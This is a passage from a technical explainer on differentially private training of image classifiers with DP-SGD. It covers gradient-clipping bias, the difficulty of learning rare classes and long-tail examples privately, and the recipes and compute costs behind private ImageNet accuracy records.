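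When C falls between the gradient lengths of easy and hard images, clipping shrinks the hard images' gradients and leaves the easy ones unchanged. Images that the network already gets right then have relatively more influence on training. Rare classes are especially affected because their gradients tend to be longer.

In ordinary training, gradients shrink as the network learns to classify more images correctly, but in private training they may stay large. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) cites 2019 experiments by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which DP-SGD's gradients did not shrink to zero. Bu and colleagues argue that a strict privacy budget ends training while gradients are still large, so DP-SGD clips a large share of them throughout. They found that DP-SGD clipped every gradient at every step when fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to generate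 text, and 20 to 60% of them in several text-classification tasks.

Kurakin and colleagues provide indirect evidence about gradient lengths on ImageNet. Their σ = 0 sweep suggests that few gradients are longer than 10, and the loss at C = 1 suggests that many are longer than 1. The sweep does not show how the lengths differ between easy and hard images or how they change during training.

### When the bias matters

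Clipping does little harm if the images' gradients are spread symmetrically around the true gradient. Chen and colleagues prove this by pairing each gradient with its mirror image around the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 0) and two images have gradients (4, 4) and (−2, −4), which average to the true gradient. Clipping both to length 1 gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.45, −0.89). Their sum is (0.26, −0.19), which has a positive component along the true gradient. The same holds for every such pair, so the average clipped gradient never points against the true gradient.

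The theorem also limits how much clipping can slow training. If the true gradient g is no longer than ¾C, the expected inner product of g and the clipped gradient is at least ‖g‖² times the probability that an image's gradient lies within C/4 of g. When C is small and the gradients are widely spread, that probability can be close to zero, and the theorem then no longer rules out very slow training.

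Clipping can work even when gradients are not symmetric. If most images are already well classified, their gradients may scatter evenly around zero and cancel, while the rest scatter around a useful direction. The bias is harmful when a few images have large gradients in one direction and many have small gradients in the opposite direction, as with the records −3, −3 and 9.

To see which case applies in practice, Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and σ = 1.1, and plotted each image's gradient projected onto two random directions. The plots were clearly lopsided before training and became more symmetric during it. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because high-dimensional data often look symmetric in random two-dimensional projections even when they are not. Chen and colleagues did not run the test on ImageNet.

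Koloskova and colleagues study how large the bias can get without the symmetry assumption. Clipping only the average gradient of the whole dataset shortens it without changing its direction, so training is slower but can still reach the same solution.

When clipping applies to individual images, as in DP-SGD, the result depends on their spread, τ, the typical distance between one image's gradient and the average. (This τ comes from the data and has nothing to do with the noise multiplier.) Training can then bring the length of the true gradient down to roughly

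$$\min\left\{\tau,\; \frac{\tau^2}{C}\right\},$$

and on some problems it can get no lower, however long it runs or however small the learning rate. The τ²/C arises because only gradients longer than C lose anything. A gradient of length L > C loses L − C, which is less than L²/C, and near a minimum the average of L² is about τ². Doubling a large C therefore halves the worst-case bias, while the noise doubles.

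In DP-SGD, a larger batch reduces the random variation from sampling images but leaves this bias term unchanged. Averaging the gradients of several augmented copies of an image before clipping, as De and colleagues do, may help by reducing τ.

The formula gives the worst-case bias. For the records −3, −3 and 9, τ is about 5.7. At C = 1, the formula gives a bias of around 5.7, but training actually stops where the true gradient is 3.5 long. At C = 8, the formula gives 4, but the actual bias is zero because no gradient at the best x is longer than 8.

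### Clipping without choosing C

Adaptive clipping adjusts C during training, for example by privately estimating a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths. Bu and colleagues point out that this replaces one setting with others, such as which quantile to estimate and how much of the privacy budget to use for the estimate.

Their own method, automatic clipping, removes C altogether. It multiplies each image's gradient by

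$$\frac{1}{\lVert g_i\rVert + \gamma},$$

where γ is a small constant, 0.01 by default. Every gradient ends up shorter than 1, so the noise and the privacy accounting stay the same as for ordinary clipping with C = 1. With γ = 0, every gradient would have length exactly 1, as in De and colleagues' update with a very small C.

Adding γ fixes the stalling, which Bu and colleagues call the "lazy region". With records −3 and 3 and x = 2, the two gradients are 5 and −1. Without γ, they normalise to +1 and −1, which cancel. With γ = 0.01, they average 0.004, which pushes x towards 0, but very weakly, since the true gradient is 2. Automatic clipping does not fix the reversed direction, because for the records −3, −3 and 9 it still gives about +1/3 at x = 0. Bu and colleagues prove that their method converges at the same rate as ordinary training, but they assume symmetric gradients.

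The accuracy gains on images are small. Each figure below is an average over five runs. The CIFAR-10 network started from pre-trained weights, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | ε | Standard clipping | Automatic clipping | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 98.04% | 98.15% | 99.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 86.04% | 86.36% | 89.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.44% | 92.70% | 94.42% |
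| ImageNette | 8 | 60.29% | 60.71% | 71.11% |

Bu and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant on every dataset, but on ImageNette the 95% confidence intervals, about half a point either way, overlap. The main benefit is less tuning, because only the learning rate has to be searched. They estimate a roughly fivefold reduction in their language experiments.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding Gaussian noise to each image's gradient before clipping. With enough noise, clipping treats long and short gradients more evenly on average. For the records −3, −3 and 9 at x = 0, noise with standard deviation 10 changes the average clipped gradient from +0.33 to about −0.05, which has the right sign but is much smaller. The method worked on problems with up to ten dimensions. In a network with millions of weights, the noise would be so much longer than the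 gradient that clipping would leave almost none of the signal.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, can also make the clipping threshold C less important. If every gradient is clipped, C scales the numerator and denominator of Adam's update equally and cancels. But the noise inflates the denominator, so Adam gives all weights nearly the same step size and loses its advantage. In 2025, Hudişteanu and colleagues compared optimisers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Ordinary private Adam reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for DP-SGD. Rescaling the gradients before clipping did worse, at 64.4%. Their optimiser, which updates only the weights with the largest accumulated gradients, reached 71.4%.

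They fixed C = 1 throughout, including in the ImageNet run that reached 38.1% accuracy, and report that their method does not require tuning C. Their convergence proof assumes that clipping affects only a negligible fraction of the gradients, and they leave the effect of clipping bias to future work.

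## Why are many classes and rare examples hard to learn privately?

A privately trained model learns mainly what many images have in common. ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images for each of its 1,000 classes, while MNIST has about 6,000 and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 for each of their 10 classes. Within a class, some kinds of image are rarer still. The noise that hides any one image also hides much of the signal from a handful of similar images. Having fewer images per class probably explains a good part of the accuracy lost on ImageNet, while rare images seem to explain a smaller part.

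### Images per class

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet recipes compared earlier add about the same total noise to each weight, but they differ in how many images push the weights in the same useful direction. The earlier signal-to-noise calculation shows that, in both recipes, one image that always pushes the same way with a gradient of length C moves the weights by about 1.37 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. If k such images push the same way, they move the weights k times as far.

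Only a small part of a real image's gradient points in a direction that helps the network recognise the image's class. Suppose, for illustration, that this component is 0.01C.

| Images that share the direction | Number | Total push, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| A CIFAR-10 class | 5,000 | 68 |
| An ImageNet class | 1,280 | 18 |
| A CIFAR-100 class | 500 | 6.8 |
| A rare kind of image | 10 | 0.14 |

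The value 0.01 is invented, but the ratios between the rows do not depend on it. At ε = 8, an ImageNet class has about a quarter of the signal of a CIFAR-10 class, and the signal from ten similar images is too small to distinguish from the noise.

Comparing the batches gives the same factor. A CIFAR-10 batch of 4,096 holds about 410 images of each class, and an ImageNet batch of 16,384 holds about 16. Each class therefore contributes a hundred times less to the average gradient on ImageNet, while the noise per weight is only 4.8 times smaller. ImageNet's longer training offsets another factor of 5.4, which leaves the signal 3.9 times weaker relative to the noise.

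Results on CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate of how much having fewer images per class lowers accuracy. Lowering ε from 8 to 2 on CIFAR-10 weakens the signal by a factor of about 3.6, and the best accuracy reported by De and colleagues fell from 81.4% to 65.9%. If ImageNet behaved like CIFAR-10, having fewer images per class would lower accuracy by about 15 points, on top of the 14 that CIFAR-10 already loses at ε = 8. The best ImageNet run loses almost 38 points, which would leave about 9 for other causes.

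The number of images per class can't be the only thing that matters, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same number, yet MNIST loses 1.3 points of accuracy and CIFAR-10 loses 14. Handwritten digits of the same class look much more alike than photographs of cats do, so their gradients are probably more similar.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 gives a nearly controlled test of how the number of classes and the examples per class affect private training. Both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same size, but CIFAR-10 divides them into 10 classes of 5,000 and CIFAR-100 into 100 classes of 500. Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Square Roots*, ran DP-SGD on both with the same VGG network (a plain stack of convolutional layers), batches of 512, 20 passes through the data, a clipping norm of C = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Because the dataset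 size, batch size and number of steps are equal, each ε requires the same noise multiplier on both datasets. They tuned only the learning rate separately for each dataset and privacy budget.

| ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 24.7% |

At ε = 8, accuracy is about 40 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but not all of that gap is due to privacy. CIFAR-100 is harder for any network, partly because its classes are finer (five of them are kinds of tree). Without privacy, Wide ResNets pass 95% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100, so the harder task could account for around half of the gap. Kalinin and colleagues do not report their own network's accuracy without privacy, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap is due to privacy.

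Raising ε from 0.5 to 8 doubled accuracy on CIFAR-100 but increased it by less than a third on CIFAR-10, which suggests that noise is a larger part of the problem when there are many classes. The paper's own method, which makes the noise of each step partly cancel the noise of earlier steps, also helped more on CIFAR-100. At ε = 8, it raised accuracy from 24.7% to 30.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.5% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10. With only three runs each, the margins of error are 2 or 3 points.

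The test can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images per class, because one rises as the other falls. The training recipe is also weak, since its CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8 is 17 percentage points below the best result from De and colleagues. Better training might narrow or widen the gap between the two datasets.

### What the guarantee forbids

The limit described so far comes from the noise in DP-SGD, but the privacy guarantee itself also restricts what any private method can learn from very few images.

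Take a training image whose label nobody could guess from the rest of the data. If there are K equally likely labels, a network trained without the image labels it correctly with probability 1/K. By the definition of differential privacy, adding the image can raise this probability to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K} + \delta .$$

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this limit holds even for a weak form of privacy that hides only the labels. At ε = 1, the limit tightens from 27% with 10 classes to 0.27% with 1,000. At ε = 8, it has no effect, because $e^8$ ≈ 2,981 exceeds even ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

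But a single pair (ε, δ) understates how well DP-SGD hides an image. With settings close to those of the two recipes above, the attacker is in effect comparing two bell curves 1.37 standard deviations apart. An outcome with probability 1/K under one curve has probability at most $\Phi(1.37 - z)$ under the other, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability 1/K. For K = 1,000 classes, z is 3.09 and the limit is about 4%. If k similar images share an unguessable label, the curves are 1.37k standard deviations apart.

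| Similar images | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 93% | 66% | 36% |
| 3 | over 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee greatly restricts learning from one or two images but hardly restricts learning from four, and it doesn't prevent a network from learning an ImageNet class with 1,280 images. To reach these upper limits, however, every image would have to contribute its full gradient in a single known direction. DP-SGD falls far short of that, so most of the accuracy lost on ordinary classes comes from the training method rather than the privacy guarantee.

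### Memorising the long tail

One or two images matter more than they might seem to because photographs are long-tailed, with a few common kinds and many rare ones. A class such as "bird" includes many species, seen from different angles, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman models each class as a mixture of such subpopulations and assumes that a network can't classify one reliably until it has been trained on an example from it.

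Suppose a dataset of n images contains only one image of some kind. Memorising its label improves accuracy on future images of that kind if they make up about 1/n of all photographs, but doesn't help if the image is a one-off or a labelling mistake. It's impossible to tell which from one example, so the best strategy is to memorise all such images, including the useless ones.

In one of Feldman's calculations, 50,000 images are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the images are then the only one from their subpopulation. An algorithm that doesn't fit these images has an error rate about 7 points above the best possible rate, which is around 15% with ten classes.

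In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea on real images, using networks trained without differential privacy. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a network labels it correctly when the image is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared the networks trained with each image to those trained without it.

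About 32% of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a single training image had a clear effect on a particular test image. The pairs covered 2.9% of the test set, and most of those test images depended on only one training image. They found many such pairs in CIFAR-100 too, while memorisation mattered much less on MNIST.

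### How much of the gap does this explain?

Losing the long tail of rare examples seems to explain only a few points of the ImageNet accuracy gap. If removing the most memorised images, almost a third of the training set, lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, being unable to memorise them is unlikely to lower it by 38.

The theory also predicts small losses. With 10 classes, 50,000 images and 5,000 subpopulations, Feldman calculates that limiting memorisation lowers accuracy by at least 1.5 points, and with 25,000 subpopulations by at least 3.1. This limit is equivalent to label privacy at ε = ln 6, or about 1.8. De and colleagues lost about 29 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. Feldman's figures are minimums and count only subpopulations with a single image, so the true loss from the long tail could be several times larger, but it would have to be about ten times larger to account for all 29 points.

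Training accuracy is further evidence. An ordinary network typically gets 95 to 100% of its training images right, even when it does much worse on new ones. The average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, and Feldman notes that this gap is remarkably small in private training. So the best private ImageNet network, which gets 60.8% of test images wrong, presumably gets about 60% of its training images wrong too. Even if these included every image with a high memorisation score, the rest would be images that ordinary networks fit without much memorising, and they would make up more than a quarter of the dataset. The private network has therefore not learned even the common patterns well.

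Networks misclassify rare images first as privacy tightens. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ranked images by the strictest privacy level at which a network could still classify them. Feldman reports that the images private networks misclassified were outliers or unusual examples of their class.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorisation applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps a network handle new combinations of features. If so, not memorising could harm generalisation more than it does in Feldman's model, which treats every subpopulation separately.

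### Unequal losses

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy much more for under-represented classes and subgroups. Their gender classifier was less accurate on black faces than on white faces, and private training widened the gap. They attribute this to both gradient clipping and added noise.

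The long-tail theory predicts the same pattern. In another of Feldman's examples, two groups have the same number of subpopulations, but one has 50,000 images and the other 10,000. The same limit on memorisation lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one.

But private training doesn't always harm some groups more than others. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned, at ε = 8, a network pretrained on public photographs, using MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 chest X-rays. They grouped patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and compared each subgroup's score with that of the whole population. The private network's disparities were not systematically worse than those of a network fine-tuned without privacy. The differences between the two networks varied more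 for small subgroups but averaged about zero at every group size. Results on CheXpert were similar.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. The chest X-ray network had learned useful features before private training began and lost little accuracy overall, which left little room for unequal losses. It was also scored by the area under the curve, which measures how well a network ranks sick patients above healthy ones rather than how often it gives the right label. A private network trained from scratch on ImageNet loses far more accuracy, and Berrada and colleagues did not test how that loss is distributed across classes.

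### Weak features under noise

Two recent theories replace the count of images with the strength of the feature that a network has to learn. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, study a small convolutional network with two classes, each with a common feature and a rare one. Their upper bound on the test loss for a group of images includes a privacy error proportional to

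$$\frac{1}{(\text{share of the data}) \times (\text{clipping factor}) \times (\text{feature-to-noise ratio})}.$$

The feature-to-noise ratio is the length of the feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the clipping factor is smaller for groups with longer gradients. If clipping affects two groups equally, a group with a quarter of the other's images and a feature half as strong has about eight times the privacy error. Rare images are therefore harder to learn privately, both because there are few of them and because their features are often weak.

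To test this, Xu and Chen trained networks at ε = 3. On MNIST, the misclassified digits were mostly badly written. They then padded each image and shrank it back to its original size, so the object took up less of the picture. With 75% padding, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. The drop fits the theory, but shrinking an object also removes detail, which would lower a non-private network's accuracy too.

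Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, analyse a similar network without clipping. In their model each image consists of a feature that determines the label and a patch of random background, and R is the length of the feature divided by that of the background. For n training images, they prove that the private network learns the feature if, ignoring constants and logarithms,

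$$R\,n\,\varepsilon \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R^{p}\,n \ge 1,$$

where p is a number above 2 that depends on the network. Only the condition on Rnε comes from privacy. It means that with half as many images, the feature has to be twice as strong to be learnable at the same ε.

However, the privacy condition is stricter only when ε is below $R^{p-1}$. With p = 3 and a feature a tenth as long as the background, the threshold is 0.01. The hidden constants could change this threshold a lot, so the theorem supports the general idea that weak features need more data, but it doesn't explain a loss at ε = 8. Both theories also assume only two classes, so neither covers what happens as that number grows.

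### Better features or much more data

If weak features are the problem, giving the network good features from the start should help. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) tested this with ScatterNet, a set of fixed filters that detect edges and textures at several angles and scales. The filters are not trained on the private images, so they use none of the privacy budget. ScatterNet turns each CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 numbers, and DP-SGD then trains a classifier on them.

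| Model, CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained on the pixels | 59.2% |
| Linear classifier on ScatterNet features | 67.0% |
| Convolutional network on ScatterNet features | 69.3% |

The linear classifier's advantage does not come from having fewer weights. On MNIST it had more weights than the ordinary network (40,000 versus 26,000) and was still more accurate. On CIFAR-10, shrinking the ordinary network to about the size of the linear classifier had little effect on its accuracy.

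Tramèr and Boneh attribute the gain to faster learning. The best learning rate for private training was about ten times lower than for noiseless training, and they found that at that low rate networks learned about equally fast with and without noise. The ScatterNet models needed fewer steps, so they got further before the budget ran out. This suggests why many classes are hard to learn privately. A network that has to learn finer distinctions from scratch needs more steps, and under a fixed budget, taking more steps means adding more noise at each one.

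One experiment tested how much data could replace good features by adding up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, at ε = 3. The ordinary network needed about ten times as many private images to overtake the models using ScatterNet features. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had labeled the added images, so the privacy guarantee in this experiment may be slightly weaker than stated.

Better training methods have since achieved part of the gain that came from the extra data. De and colleagues reached 70.7% accuracy at ε = 3 by training from scratch on only the original 50,000 images, just above the best ScatterNet result.

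Tramèr and Boneh doubted that linear classifiers on such features could compete on ImageNet, but thought the features might speed up private training of convolutional networks there. In earlier non-private work, a six-layer network on ScatterNet features had matched the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. None of the ImageNet runs described so far used such fixed features.

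## What raises ImageNet accuracy without outside data?

Private ImageNet accuracy rose from a few percent to 39.2% mainly because researchers trained with much larger batches, made each noisy step more effective, and found a way to search for good settings using little compute. Newer optimisers have not exceeded 39.2%, though one came within about a point with a quarter as many GPUs.

### Larger batches

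If the batch size B and the noise multiplier σ grow by the same factor, the noise per weight, σ/B, stays the same while ε falls. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet with a ResNet-18. From one run to the next, they multiplied B, σ and the number of passes over the data by four, so every run took about 12,500 steps.

| Batch size | Passes | σ | Accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0028 | 56% | 9.8 × 10⁸ |
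| 4,096 | 40 | 0.011 | 57.5% | 6.1 × 10⁷ |
| 16,384 | 160 | 0.045 | 57.9% | 3.5 × 10⁶ |
| 65,536 | 640 | 0.18 | 57.2% | 6.7 × 10⁴ |

Accuracy stayed near 57% while ε fell by a factor of about 15,000, but this required computing 64 times as many gradients. The extra passes are essential, since accuracy collapsed in earlier runs that used only ten passes.

None of the four runs provides useful privacy. Even in the last row, σ is far below 2, so sampling gives little protection. Larger batches would strengthen that protection, but they could not push ε much below about 670, the value the rule based on η gives for this noise per weight and 12,500 steps. Reaching ε = 8 requires more noise per weight, fewer steps or more images.

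The penalty for low σ disappears in the earlier run with batches of about a million images (6.2% accuracy at ε = 72). At that run's σ of 2.9, the rule gives ε ≈ 73, almost exactly the reported value. But the run's 640 passes through the data were fewer than 800 steps, which is probably why its accuracy was so low.

On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 with batch sizes from 256 to 16,384, retuning the learning rate and σ for each one. Validation accuracy rose by about 8 points over that range. In ordinary training with a fixed number of passes, larger batches usually leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

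As batch size increased, the best number of steps fell quickly at first and then levelled off, after which doubling the batch doubled the computation. The best learning rate grew in proportion to batch size at first and then stayed constant. De and colleagues suggest batches of about 2,048 on this task when computing power is limited.

### The CIFAR-10 recipe, step by step

De and colleagues also measured how much each part of their recipe adds to accuracy. They started from a WRN-40-4 without batch normalisation, trained at ε = 8 with batches of 256, and made one change at a time. They trained on 45,000 images, tested on the other 5,000, and reported medians of five runs.

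| Change | Validation accuracy | Gain | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.8% | – | 51.2% |
| Add group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 | 67.9% |
| Raise the batch size to 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 | 73.4% |
| Standardise the weights | 71.2% | 1.2 | 74.7% |
| Average 16 augmented copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 | 79.4% |
| Average the weights over time | 79.7% | 1.3 | 81.5% |

The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Weight standardisation, for example, helps most with large batches, and its 1.2-point gain here is about the size of the spread between runs. Group normalisation and the augmented copies produce the large gains.

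**Group normalisation** improves the signal without changing the privacy noise. Without normalisation, the values inside a 40-layer network can grow or shrink from layer to layer, which slows training. De and colleagues stress that the normalisation layers must be on the residual branch, the part of each block whose output the network adds to the block's input.

**Larger batches** reduce the noise per weight.

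**Weight standardisation** takes the incoming weights of each output channel in a convolution, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation before the network uses them. This keeps the signal at a steady scale and prevents noise that shifts or rescales all of a channel's weights together from changing the output.

**Augmented copies** make each image's gradient more useful without adding noise. Ordinary training shows the network one randomly cropped or flipped copy of an image at a time. In private training, De and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy, probably because the random changes make the gradients more variable and learning slower. They instead compute the gradients of K copies, average them, and only then clip:

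$$\text{contribution of image } i \;=\; \text{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_{i,j}\right).$$

Suppose an image has two copies with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), and C = 1. The gradients average to (2, 0), which clipping shortens to (1, 0). The image still contributes a vector no longer than C, so hiding it takes no extra noise. If each copy were clipped separately, the clipped gradients would add up to about (1.79, 0), and in the worst case the sum would have length 2. Hiding the image would then take twice as much noise, or 16 times as much with 16 copies.

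Accuracy rose steadily as De and colleagues increased K from 2 to 32 on a WRN-16-4. The computation grows in proportion to K.

Sander and colleagues suggest another reason why augmented copies help. Without augmentation, a network soon learns the easy images, whose gradients then shrink almost to zero, so training steps on them waste privacy budget. In their plots of gradient lengths during ImageNet-style training, a growing number went to zero without augmentation, while strong augmentation kept the lengths closer together.

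**Averaging the weights** reduces the effect of noise that DP-SGD has already added to them. Training proceeds as usual, but the final model is an exponential moving average of the weights from each step. The noise pushes the weights in different directions at different steps, so part of it cancels in the average. Averaging uses no extra privacy budget because the guarantee already covers the weights at every step.

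The average covers a short window of steps at first and a longer one as training continues. At step t, the old average makes up at most (1 + t)/(10 + t) of the new one. With that schedule, the last fifth of a run contributes almost 90% of the final average.

At the end of training, training accuracy was only about 2 points above validation accuracy, so the network was still fitting its training images poorly. De and colleagues therefore removed weight decay and dropout, which keep a network from fitting those images too closely. They expect that whatever speeds up fitting in ordinary training will probably raise accuracy in private training too.

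### Carrying the recipe to ImageNet

For ImageNet, De and colleagues trained an NF-ResNet-50, which has weight standardisation built in and needs no normalisation layers. They used batches of 16,384, four copies of each image, a constant learning rate of 4 and weight averaging, and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8.

They did not repeat the step-by-step comparison on ImageNet and tried only a few settings, so their experiments do not show how much each ingredient contributes there or whether settings that suit CIFAR-10 also suit ImageNet.

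### Searching at 1/128 of the cost

Sander and colleagues made that search affordable by separating the privacy accounting from the training. A network's weights receive noise of size σ/B at each step, so a run with a small batch and a proportionally small σ should behave much like the large one. Their procedure for ImageNet went like this:

1. Start from the run to imitate, with B = 16,384, σ = 2.5 and 72,000 steps.
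2. Divide B and σ by 128, which gives B = 128 and σ ≈ 0.02. Keep the number of steps.
3. Compare learning rates, augmentations, networks and optimisers in this cheap setting.
4. Train once at full size with the best settings, and report the ε of that run.

The full-size run takes four days on 32 A100 GPUs. The small one takes less than a day on a single A100.

The small runs offer no meaningful privacy because σ is so low. That does no harm on ImageNet, which is public, but if the training images were sensitive, the search would have to use similar public data instead.

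Small runs overstate the accuracy of the large run on ImageNet. At the same noise per weight and number of steps, ImageNet accuracy fell steadily each time the batch doubled, while CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed. Sander and colleagues suspect that the randomness of small batches helps training, as it does without privacy. Small runs can still rank the settings, since the best settings were the same at all four small batch sizes from 128 to 1,024.

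In the runs with B = 128, they found these gains over the settings of De and colleagues:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 8 instead of 4, still without momentum | +1.0 |
| Shorter weight average (decay 0.999 instead of 0.99999) | +1.2 |
| Eight mildly altered copies of each image instead of four | +3.0 |
| Majority vote over altered copies of each test image | +0.4 |

The copies were again the most valuable change. Mild alterations (a crop near the centre, a horizontal flip and a small colour change) worked best, and stronger augmentations popular in ordinary training helped less.

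One full-size run with these settings reached 36.1%, against 30.2% for a rerun of the older recipe. Both figures exclude the majority vote to keep the comparison fair. The 5.9-point gain is close to the 5.2 points predicted from the small runs, also without the vote.

They then changed the balance between steps and noise, as described earlier, and reached the record 39.2% accuracy in a single run of 18,000 steps with batches of 32,768, a learning rate of 32 and σ = 2.5.

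They also used the low-compute runs to compare networks and optimisers. NF-ResNet-50 performed best, followed by ordinary ResNets and then vision transformers. They attribute this to convolutional networks having useful built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related, which transformers have to learn through noisy training steps. DP-SGD without momentum beat Adam-type optimisers even for the transformers, which normally train better with Adam.

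Such details can matter a lot. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Sander and colleagues moved group normalisation in a WRN-16-4 from before each activation function to after it. Accuracy rose clearly, and augmented copies of the images helped only with the new order. A run that imitated this training with an eighth of the compute showed the same pattern.

### What the runs cost

The record run went through the dataset about 460 times, compared with about 90 in ordinary training. It also computed eight gradients for each image on every pass, or about 3,700 per image in total.

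| ImageNet run | Batch size | Steps | Passes | Copies | Gradients per training image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without privacy | 1,024 | 112,500 | 90 | 1 | 90 | 75.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50, ε = 8, 2022 | 16,384 | 71,589 | 920 | 4 | 3,700 | 32.4% |
| NF-ResNet-50, ε = 8, 2023 | 16,384 | 72,000 | 920 | 8 | 7,400 | 36.1% |
| NF-ResNet-50, ε = 8, 2023 record | 32,768 | 18,000 | 460 | 8 | 3,700 | 39.2% |

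The record 39.2% run used about 40 times as many gradients as ordinary training, but no more than the 32.4% run and half as many as the 36.1% run. Its gain over the 32.4% run therefore came from better settings, not from more computation in the final run.

Sander and colleagues report that the run with batches of 16,384 and four copies of each image took four days on 32 GPUs. They do not state a time for the record run, but it probably took about as long because it computed nearly the same number of gradients. They note that the same hardware can train a standard non-private network in a few hours.

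Each private gradient also takes more compute than an ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues explain that private training can in principle use one forward pass and two backward passes, where ordinary training needs one of each. The first backward pass finds the length of each image's gradient, and the second adds up the clipped gradients. This should take roughly 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, which matches their measurement for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (547 seconds per pass over the training set instead of 366). De and colleagues measured a far larger slowdown, about ninefold, for an NF-ResNet-50 on Google's TPU chips. The overhead depends on the software and hardware.

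An accelerator typically fits only 64 or 128 images in memory for a ResNet-50, far fewer than a batch of 32,768. Kurakin and colleagues estimate that processing all of ImageNet at once would take over 9,000 accelerators. Researchers instead process each batch in small pieces, add up the clipped gradients, and update the weights once per batch. This gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once but takes longer.

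More computing power alone would probably not raise the record much. Doubling B and σ again would double the computation, but σ is already above 2, so ε would hardly change and the noise per weight would stay the same. The search tried up to 16 copies, and using more than eight did not help. More computing power could still allow a wider search or a larger network.

### DP-MicroAdam

Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% at ε = 8 with much less hardware. They trained a WRN-16-4 for 8.5 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 68 GPU-days, compared with 128 GPU-days for the older four-day run on 32 GPUs. The exact reduction in compute is hard to judge because their paper lists H100s for the older run too, but Sander and colleagues, who reran it, used A100s, which are slower.

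Their optimiser, DP-MicroAdam, clips gradients and adds noise just as DP-SGD does. It then changes only a small share of the weights at each step:

1. Add the new noisy gradient to a store of leftovers from earlier steps.
2. Pick the k weights with the largest totals, about 1% of all weights.
3. Put the totals for all other weights back in the store, rounded to four bits each to save memory.
4. Update the weights with the rule of Adam, calculated from the values picked in the most recent steps.

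Steps 1 to 4 use only gradients that already contain noise, so they cost no privacy.

The store should help weak but steady signals. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 1% as large as the noise in one step. After the store has accumulated gradients for 10,000 steps, the signal has grown 10,000-fold and the noise only 100-fold, so the two are equal. After 40,000 steps, the signal is twice as large as the noise. In practice, the optimiser empties a weight's entry whenever it picks that weight, so few entries accumulate for that long.

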